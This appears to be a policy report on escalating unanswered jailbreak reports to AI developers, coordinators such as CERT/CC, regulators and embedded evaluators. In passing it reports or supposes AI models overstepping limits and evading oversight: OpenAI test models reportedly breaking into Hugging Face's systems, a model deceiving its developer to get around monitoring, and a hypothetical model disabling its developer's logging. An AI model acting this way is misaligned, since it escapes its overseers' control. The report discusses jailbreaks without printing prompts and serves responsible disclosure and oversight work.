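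The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if the developer has no near-term fix, but it can't be lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain goes straight to level 0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have counted as serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is at level 0, because every scanner already detects it. The principle is sensible, and Google (2023) had already applied it by excluding from its bounty harmful answers that people could find online. But it also allows a jailbreak's level to fall while the developer does nothing, so a company could leave a report unanswered until rival models caught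 up and then correctly grade the jailbreak as harmless. Testers should ask for a grade based on the tools available on the day they reported the jailbreak.

Discoverability is a bigger problem because a public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. If all four scores run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the worst possible jailbreak would total 12 while the reporter kept it confidential and 16 once someone had posted it.

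This is a reasonable measure of the immediate danger, since attackers can't use a technique they don't know. But it is a poor guide to how urgently the developer should act, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same technique. One of the two essayists, Barton-Cooper or Gleave, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public methods. Anthropic is shortening the deadlines it gives other companies because AI makes such rediscovery more likely, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

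The scale also gives testers a bad incentive, because cooperating with the developer lowers the score and posting the prompt raises it. Anthropic could solve this by scoring how hard the technique would be for a stranger to find, regardless of what the reporter does. The draft already gives full marks to techniques so easy to find that they are effectively public, but it doesn't specify how to score an easy technique that is also confidential. For now, testers should report how long the jailbreak took to find and whether they built it from public methods.

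### The dispute over NDAs and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the weapons bounties mainly because the NDAs have no end date. Traditional software embargoes expire, and they let researchers privately tell other affected parties. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why researchers would accept such terms, with no guarantee of payment, "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

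The NDAs may also put off good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on Hacker News to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One user said the work was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled people stay away, and OpenAI may still get all the applicants it needs.

Secrecy is a bigger problem when developers also judge the submissions. If the developer rejects a jailbreak, the participant can't show it to an outside expert without breaking the NDA, so no outsider can check the decision. This also makes bounty results harder to interpret. In Fable 5's bounty, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only for specific tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. This is useful evidence that the safeguards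 are hard to beat, but its strength depends on how the developer decides what counts as universal. A participant could not publicly dispute such a decision if an NDA covered the finding.

An independent grader would sometimes side with the developer. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* points out that researchers and developers often use different definitions, without either side acting in bad faith. Moussouris herself took Anthropic's side in a dispute over Fable 5. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said the model had refused to review some insecure code for security issues but had agreed to fix it, which she called "the model working as intended". Developers who believe testers exaggerate should therefore see some advantage in outside review.

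Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a developer overrule the independent expert on appeal, but only with approval from the company's leadership. The developer would also have to include such cases in published statistics, so that habitual under-grading would damage its reputation.

Before the essay appeared, OpenAI had addressed some of these complaints by replacing its short bounty windows with a continuous programme, and Anthropic had done so by publishing its draft scale and opening the cyber channel. Both companies and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about jailbreaks, so other developers may still learn of a jailbreak when a participant stays silent. However, outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish this.

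These changes leave the weapons NDAs in place, but the developers' safety argument justifies only part of the secrecy they require. It justifies keeping the prompt and the model's answers secret, perhaps even after a fix, because someone could adapt the prompt or try it on another model. It doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to fix it, or keeping the finding from a government agency responsible for countering biological weapons. Telling more people increases the risk of a leak, but a developer could reduce that risk by naming the officials and companies a tester may contact and requiring a secure channel.

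Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Testers could also notify governments and any other developer whose models a jailbreak affects.

### What the programmes would have offered Barton-Cooper

xAI had no programme for jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper sent his report through the only channel the company offered. He had not signed an NDA, so he was free to write about the report when nobody answered it.

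If he had found the same jailbreak in an OpenAI model in October 2025, he would have been too late to apply for the company's bounty, which closed to applications on 15 September. He could apply today, but to win he would need more than evidence about a chemical weapon. He would have to show that the prompt also worked on OpenAI's biology questions. Anthropic's bounty does cover chemical weapons. Joining it would probably have got him a reply from a person and might have earned him up to $25,000, but he would have needed Anthropic's consent to describe the jailbreak in his essay.

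A tester in his position should report the jailbreak to every affected developer before signing an NDA with any of them, because the NDA may forbid it afterwards. The tester should also ask for written permission to inform a government body and to publish a summary once the developer has fixed the flaw. If Anthropic refused, the tester could send the report to its email address for jailbreaks, giving up the reward but avoiding the bounty's NDA.

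## Taking the finding to a coordinator or a public authority

A tester whose emails go unanswered can take the finding to a coordinator or a public authority, which the developer will find harder to ignore. A coordinator may already know people on the developer's security team, and it can warn other developers whose models share the flaw. A public authority may be able to demand documents, seek fines or take a model off the market.

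Reporting to a coordinator or a public authority helps only if that body accepts this kind of finding. Coordinators accept a wide range of reports but can't make a developer act on them. Several authorities can punish developers, but their reporting rules mostly cover accidents that have already hurt someone, rather than jailbreaks that have only been used in careful testing.

### How CERT/CC handles a silent vendor

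CERT/CC has the most experience with companies that don't reply. A tester can ask for its help anonymously through a web form, which has 13 compulsory fields according to *FLARE-AI*. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the vendor and any other company whose product may have the same flaw. When its 45-day period ends, CERT/CC publishes a note that lists the companies it contacted and shows which made no statement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same arrangement for AI because under it no vendor owns the flaw or can suppress it indefinitely.

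CERT/CC cannot order a vendor to fix a flaw. It relies on vendors' dislike of appearing in its public vulnerability notes, and on customers who read the notes and complain. This pressure is probably weaker on an AI developer. A hospital that learns of a security flaw in its database software has an obvious reason to demand a patch, but a chatbot's customers lose nothing directly when a stranger gets chemical weapons advice from it.

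CERT/CC might decline a report about a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. It accepts reports about anyone's systems, but its form is for vulnerabilities, and its staff don't usually judge whether a model's chemistry is dangerous. A jailbreak that helps with hacking would be closer to their usual work. A tester can make acceptance more likely by presenting the failed safeguard as the vulnerability and the harmful answers as evidence of its effects.

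### Sending one report to many recipients

While developing FLARE-AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues learned that many AI researchers have never heard of CERT/CC or similar bodies. Their paper compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases. Nine allow public disclosure, eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

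Only two of the 12, CERT/CC's form and Anthropic's form for security flaws in its own products, offer all three. A tester who wants to report xAI anonymously, have someone pass the report on and publish later can therefore use only CERT/CC. The figure of eight may also be too favorable to developers, since the paper finds little evidence that they share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

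One reporting form, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven. Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and four at coordination bodies. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. Recipients also said they needed to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question.

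FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups with a form in eight steps. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If so, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

The reporter's answers determine which questions appear next. A report needs six fields but can have up to 30. The reporter can add the steps that reproduce the flaw, a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs, and the planned publication time.

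FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. If the reporter has named a model, the tool suggests its developer and suitable coordinators and incident databases, and the reporter chooses who gets the report. The report reaches them through a direct software connection or an official email address, or the reporter can download the file and send it personally. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, and it is designed to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only the public information.

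When a developer is unresponsive, FLARE-AI helps the tester mainly by sending the report to other recipients too. A report sent to xAI through FLARE-AI may get the same automated reply as an earlier email did, but the tester can send it to CERT/CC at the same time. The paper offers no evidence yet that this leads developers to fix flaws faster, and leaves that question to future research. The security researchers who tried early versions were testing the form, not how developers responded to it. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office, though some of its recipients can forward them.

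### The proposed clearinghouse

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't assess them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do both. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and outside specialists would help it grade the reports on a single scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave developers reasonable time to make fixes. It could also host shared jailbreak examples for developers to use in training their filters.

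After the embargo, testers could publish their work under their own names and collect a reward funded by the participating developers. For each model, the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks had been found, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

This would put pressure on an unresponsive developer, which would know that officials had read the same report. If the developer disputed the severity of a finding, it would have to argue with a specialist, and if it delayed a fix, the delay would appear in the statistics.

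A clearinghouse that depends on developers' money may hesitate to embarrass them. A fixed levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a developer could stop after a bad grade. Identity checks would deter testers who fear retaliation. The clearinghouse could reduce this problem by accepting anonymous reports and checking only people who want a reward or access to other testers' findings.

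Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the Disclosure Coordination Center, which Longpre and colleagues proposed as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. In April 2025 the team was in talks about a pilot. FLARE-AI has since provided a reporting form and a delivery system, but no graders or embargo.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is between companies, so a tester can use it only indirectly and it can't replace a clearinghouse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety. These include chemical weapons, so Barton-Cooper's jailbreak would be within its scope. The institute names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories, but not xAI.

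None of these bodies can force a developer to reply, fix a model or release a tester from an NDA. CERT/CC can publish without the developer's consent, and a clearinghouse might do the same, but a company that doesn't mind bad publicity could ignore both.

### California's portal and its attorney general

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and members of the public. Anyone can submit a report confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The portal must collect the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

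A jailbreak alone doesn't qualify. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

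The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a chemical weapon as one way this could happen. A working jailbreak for chemical weapons is therefore evidence of this kind of risk, but it becomes an incident only if harm follows. The definition excludes risks from information that is available in similar form from sources other than AI models.

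External testers are most likely to come across the fourth kind. For example, an embedded evaluator measuring a model's coding ability might notice that the model had secretly disabled its developer's monitoring. That might qualify even if the model had injured nobody, because the test was not designed to provoke deception.

Even a report that qualifies may go unread, because the law requires Cal OES to review reports from developers but only allows it to review reports from the public. Cal OES doesn't have to reply, either. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but it can't order a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

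The SB 53 threshold has already excluded a real break-in. In 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI had not met the threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number, but he had said earlier that his staff were still establishing their operating procedures for serious AI reports. Bauer-Kahan thought the law left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn, and that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful.

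The attorney general may be more useful to a tester. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework or making a materially false statement about how it manages these risks, even if no harm has occurred. A tester should therefore read the developer's framework before writing to anyone. If the developer has promised to investigate credible jailbreaks promptly, for example, an ignored report with proof of delivery is evidence that it broke the promise. A breach will be much harder to show if the framework contains only vague aims.

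SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact the developer, but not to answer them, so silence alone doesn't break the law.

Testers should leave the working prompt and the model's answers out of what they submit through the portal, because the report could become public. The law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, but a jailbreak alone doesn't meet the definition of such an incident, so a report of one may not be exempt.

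### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that, like Cal OES, must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A jailbreak alone probably won't count as one in New York either, because the state uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and its clause on deceptive models, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), closely matches California's.

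The New York and California laws differ mainly in what they require after an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A tester's email could provide that information. A developer that left a well-documented report of a real incident unopened would then have to explain why it didn't know. In both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

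New York's office will also have three points of contact for each large frontier developer, which must name them in a statement filed with the office. The office keeps these contacts off its public list. An official could therefore reach a person at a company whose published address sends only automated replies, but is not required to do so for a tester.

The office can't order a repair under the provisions Morrison Foerster describes. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for breaking the developer's own framework. But the office has broad authority to make rules, including new reporting requirements. It could require developers to report credible universal jailbreaks before anyone is hurt, which would close the largest gap in both states' laws.

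### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of these authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not a model has harmed anyone. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons is evidence that a developer has not reduced such a risk enough.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

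A tester has no right to start any of this. The Act gives that role mainly to a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give a contact for the developer and explain the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

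Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. Everyone else can complain about a breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in a member state, or write to the AI Office informally. The best approach for most testers is probably to convince a member of the scientific panel, because someone with technical knowledge will then look at the evidence before an official does.

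The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, but this duty depends on harm having occurred, as California's mostly does. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that such rules will often give warning too late. The developer may see a model give dangerous help but is unlikely to see what the user does with it. If the developer has to report only confirmed harm, the chance to intervene may have passed by the time it knows of any. Gomez and Machado would instead escalate internationally as soon as a model gives credible help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also issue alerts about near misses that reveal a risk relevant to other developers. A universal jailbreak fits this category well.

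### The US and UK testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models for their governments and have the technical skill to check a tester's claims. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced harmful answers to every malicious hacking request the institute tried. The same issue reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and judged it to be about eight months behind the leading closed models on hacking.

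Either institute could give a second opinion that a developer would struggle to dismiss. But neither is a regulator, so they can't order repairs and don't owe a tester a reply. A tester should expect to approach them informally. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) shows how little leverage the UK institute has, since Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. That lack of leverage matters less when the jailbreak affects a model already on sale, because the institute can try the prompt through an ordinary account.

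A tester can also report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, through a form with at least 18 compulsory fields. The form is for security incidents, so it is poorly suited to a jailbreak that nobody has used in an attack. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a federal clearinghouse, but a tester should confirm that it takes jailbreak reports from outsiders before relying on it. The government can also act far more forcefully than CAISI, as it did in suspending access to Fable 5.

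| Authority | Who may report | What counts | What it can do to a developer | Duty to reply to a tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Cal OES and attorney general | Anyone, through the Cal OES portal | Critical safety incidents; a jailbreak alone does not qualify | Cal OES can pass reports on; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York: oversight office and attorney general, from 1 January 2027 | Anyone | Critical safety incidents; a jailbreak alone probably does not qualify | The office can add reporting rules; the attorney general can seek $1 million, then $3 million | None stated |
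| EU AI Office | Scientific panel by alert; companies using the model by complaint; others informally | A concrete risk at EU level or a breach of the AI Act | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require risk reduction or withdrawal, impose fines | None |
| US CAISI | Informal contact | No legal threshold | Evaluate models; no power to order a fix | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Informal contact | No legal threshold | Evaluate models; no power to order a fix | None |

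### Delays, leaks, politics and missing expertise

Public authorities may be slower than the developer. Cal OES was still working out its procedures more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, and it could delay a report from the public indefinitely while it handles the reports it must review. A tester can send the same summary, with the planned publication date, to a coordinator and several authorities on the same day instead of waiting for one to respond. If an authority asks for more time, the tester can ask how it plans to use that time.

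Reports can also leak. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues warn that centralised information about flaws could attract attackers before the flaws are fixed, which is a good reason to limit what the first report contains. An official doesn't need the jailbreak prompt to ask a developer why it hasn't answered. The tester can describe the type of jailbreak, the model, the dates and any response from the developer, and include a hash of the full report. The prompt should go only to a named person who needs to reproduce the result and has provided a secure channel.

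Politics is harder to deal with, because an authority might shelve a report about a company it favours or use one to punish a company it dislikes, and the public often can't tell which has happened. Semafor reported in September 2026 that organisations on the left and right had asked the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to publish. People in the UK feared that the US government alone would review frontier models.

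Sending a report to more than one country reduces the risk that a single government will bury it, but doesn't stop a government from overreacting. A tester can help prevent overreaction by stating the limits of the evidence, including whether a chemist has checked the model's instructions and whether the same answers are available elsewhere.

The bodies with the most technical skill tend to have the least power. Cal OES manages emergencies and New York's department supervises banks and insurers, so they may not have staff who can tell a serious jailbreak from one that only looks serious. CAISI and the UK institute have such staff but can't compel anyone to act. A tester can ask either of them to reproduce the jailbreak, then send the conclusion to an authority with enforcement powers. Cal OES could also ask CAISI for an assessment, because SB 53 lets it forward incident reports to the federal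 government.

New York's office should be able to hire specialists because large developers must pay an assessment that funds it. The EU has gone furthest in combining expertise with power. Besides its scientific panel, the AI Office uses outside testers, including Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI.

### The xAI report by both routes

Under the 15-day rule, Barton-Cooper would have turned to a coordinator on 15 November 2025. FLARE-AI was not yet available, so he would have filled in CERT/CC's form. If CERT/CC had accepted the case and contacted xAI that day, its 45 days would have ended on 30 December. By then xAI would have either spoken to CERT/CC or faced a public note that it had not. CERT/CC might also have reached xAI's security staff, who run a bounty programme and so presumably read their messages.

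The authorities could have done little then, because SB 53 did not take effect until 1 January 2026 and the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. But the UK institute and CAISI could have tried the prompt, and the developer would have been less likely to overlook a message from either of them than one from a stranger.

A tester with the same finding today would have more choices. In FLARE-AI, the tester would answer that the flaw had not yet caused harm, that a malicious person could use it, and that it involved no child sexual abuse material. The tool would treat the finding as a vulnerability report, which the tester could send to SpaceXAI and CERT/CC at the same time. The report should also go to other developers if the tester had shown that the prompt worked on their models.

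In California, the tester would do better to write to the attorney general than to use the portal, and would need to cite a specific commitment in SpaceXAI's framework. SpaceXAI is presumably a large developer, since SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

The EU route looks the most promising for Barton-Cooper because Gleave sits on the scientific panel. Gleave could bring the case to the panel, though he should disclose that he co-wrote an essay about it and leave the decision to other members. They would want to know which model the jailbreak affected, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. They would also want the jailbreak retested, because an alert about a flaw that xAI had already fixed would waste the panel's time.

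Barton-Cooper could have approached any of these bodies without asking xAI, but a contracted evaluator with the same evidence would first have to check whether its agreement with the developer allowed this.

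## Agreeing escalation rights before testing begins

An independent researcher whose report goes unanswered can set a deadline or write to a regulator. A contracted evaluator has usually signed an agreement that limits who it can tell about its findings, so it has to negotiate the right to do these things before it starts work.

An evaluator's bargaining position is strongest before testing begins, when it can still refuse to sign and the developer wants an independent assessment to show customers and governments. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, so a failed negotiation would now embarrass either company. Once testing is over, the developer has the findings and may be able to sue an evaluator that reveals them.

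Evaluators used to agree on few escalation rights in advance. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as "informal" and calls for formal arrangements. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, seems to have had no agreed escalation procedure either. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of hearing about it, but METR's public report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

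### What the contract should settle

The contract should name the person to whom testers can take a concern if their first contact does nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with a senior employee responsible for safety, then going to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. A single safety officer may have reasons to play down a finding or lack the authority to act on one that would be expensive to fix.

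The agreement should also set a time limit for each escalation step. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell a slow answer from a refusal, and an evaluator that visits only periodically may not learn until its next visit that the developer has done nothing.

Finally, the contract should define what the evaluator may publish. Some developers may ask for an exit clause, which would let them block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues think such a clause might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but would also let them suppress an adverse report. If the public knew that a developer had this right, an assessment with no published findings would at least look suspicious. An evaluator should accept an exit clause only if it can still take the findings to an oversight body.

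A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can look for a less demanding evaluator, so evaluators have a common interest in minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators, publishes a standard, AEF-1, that sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) quotes the standard's requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and adds that the standard doesn't specify which kinds of access are necessary in which cases. An evaluator can therefore use AEF-1 to refuse plainly inadequate access, but still has to negotiate the details.

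The forum has since also set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payments that depend on the result. These conditions make it harder for a developer to influence the evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator still needs a separate clause on what happens if the developer ignores those conclusions.

### The agreements at OpenAI

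In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the clearest escalation route. Transluce takes a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't decide which parts it reads.

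However, Transluce describes this route as one for disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions", which may not include a dispute over whether a model is safe to release. Transluce could argue that its right to raise "concerns" covers such a dispute, but with clearer wording it wouldn't have to argue this during an emergency. Transluce also mentions no time limit for any step.

Transluce will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. For released models, Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which requests for further access OpenAI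 declined.

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but it pays Transluce no fee, so it has none to withhold after a bad report. However, the two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce could lose that if they fell out.

Apollo's longer pilot has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule is hard to enforce because unfavourable evidence from inside a company is usually confidential too. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions is probably the better protection. *A Pilot Towards Embedded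 Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency".

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But the rule also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an accurate remark that embarrasses it.

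OpenAI's protocol for the pilots also covers dispute resolution and "responsible disclosure periods", and OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. This follows a principle in its September guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, summarises the principle as giving labs time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes little sense if the developer is about to release the model without fixing the problem.

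### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a month before OpenAI's pilots. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team will have employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto those reports, but it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also says the company keeps authority over "certain sensitive findings".

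Redactions were broad in METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

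An evaluator can still publish criticism under these terms. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), over which Anthropic had the same redaction rights. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

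*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. A financial auditor can apply an established accounting rule to a confidential invoice, and readers know roughly what the auditor's signature means. An AI evaluator often has to decide what the evidence means as well as whether it is accurate, so other experts need to see more of the evidence to check the conclusion.

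METR now has better terms than it had earlier in the year. For its Frontier Risk Report, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues note that the report doesn't mark each omission. The right to say that redactions mattered at least lets METR warn readers not to treat the published evidence as complete.

| Agreement | Who hears a concern next | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about omissions |
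|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI contact, executives, then the Safety and Security Committee | Intellectual property, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI's dispute process | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
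| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 reports | METR's March pilot had no published escalation procedure | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended significantly on them |

### What US law requires of financial auditors

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act tells them what to do if they find signs that a listed company has broken the law:

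1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. The auditor must report directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its resignation.
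3. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. It must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

Transluce's agreement lets it go to executives and then to a board committee, which is equivalent to the first two steps. But the published terms have no equivalent of the deadline for telling a regulator, or of the auditor's duty to tell the regulator if the company won't.

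An evaluator may have a right to escalate but be afraid to use it, because the developer could choose someone else for the next assessment and the evaluator's staff may have friends at the company. When the law requires an auditor to report a problem, the auditor can tell an angry client that it had no choice. A contract could give an AI evaluator some of the same protection by saying that it "must" report an unresolved severe finding, instead of "may".

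Section 10A also protects auditors from private lawsuits over the findings in their reports to the SEC. A developer could promise not to sue an evaluator for using the agreed escalation route, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for both testing and reporting. But the promise would bind only the developer, so a customer or business partner mentioned in the report might still sue.

The comparison with auditors has limits. Auditors escalate suspected illegal acts, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. The SEC has authority over companies' financial disclosures, whereas some government bodies that understand frontier models have no power to stop their release. An AI contract therefore needs its own definition of a severe finding and should name an authority with the power to act on it.

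### A severe finding five days before launch

Suppose an evaluator discovers five days before a model's release that the model sometimes switches off the logging its developer uses to catch misbehaviour. The developer's safety lead accepts the finding but plans to fix the problem after launch, which the evaluator thinks is too late.

Five days is realistic. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access throughout development, partly because some serious risks arise inside the company long before release. Earlier access would also give the developer more time to respond, although a late change to the model could still cause a problem just before launch.

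Under Transluce's agreement, the evaluator could contact OpenAI's executives on Thursday and the Safety and Security Committee soon afterwards. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, so the warning would reach people who could overrule management. But without a time limit for its reply, the committee could answer on Wednesday, the day after the launch.

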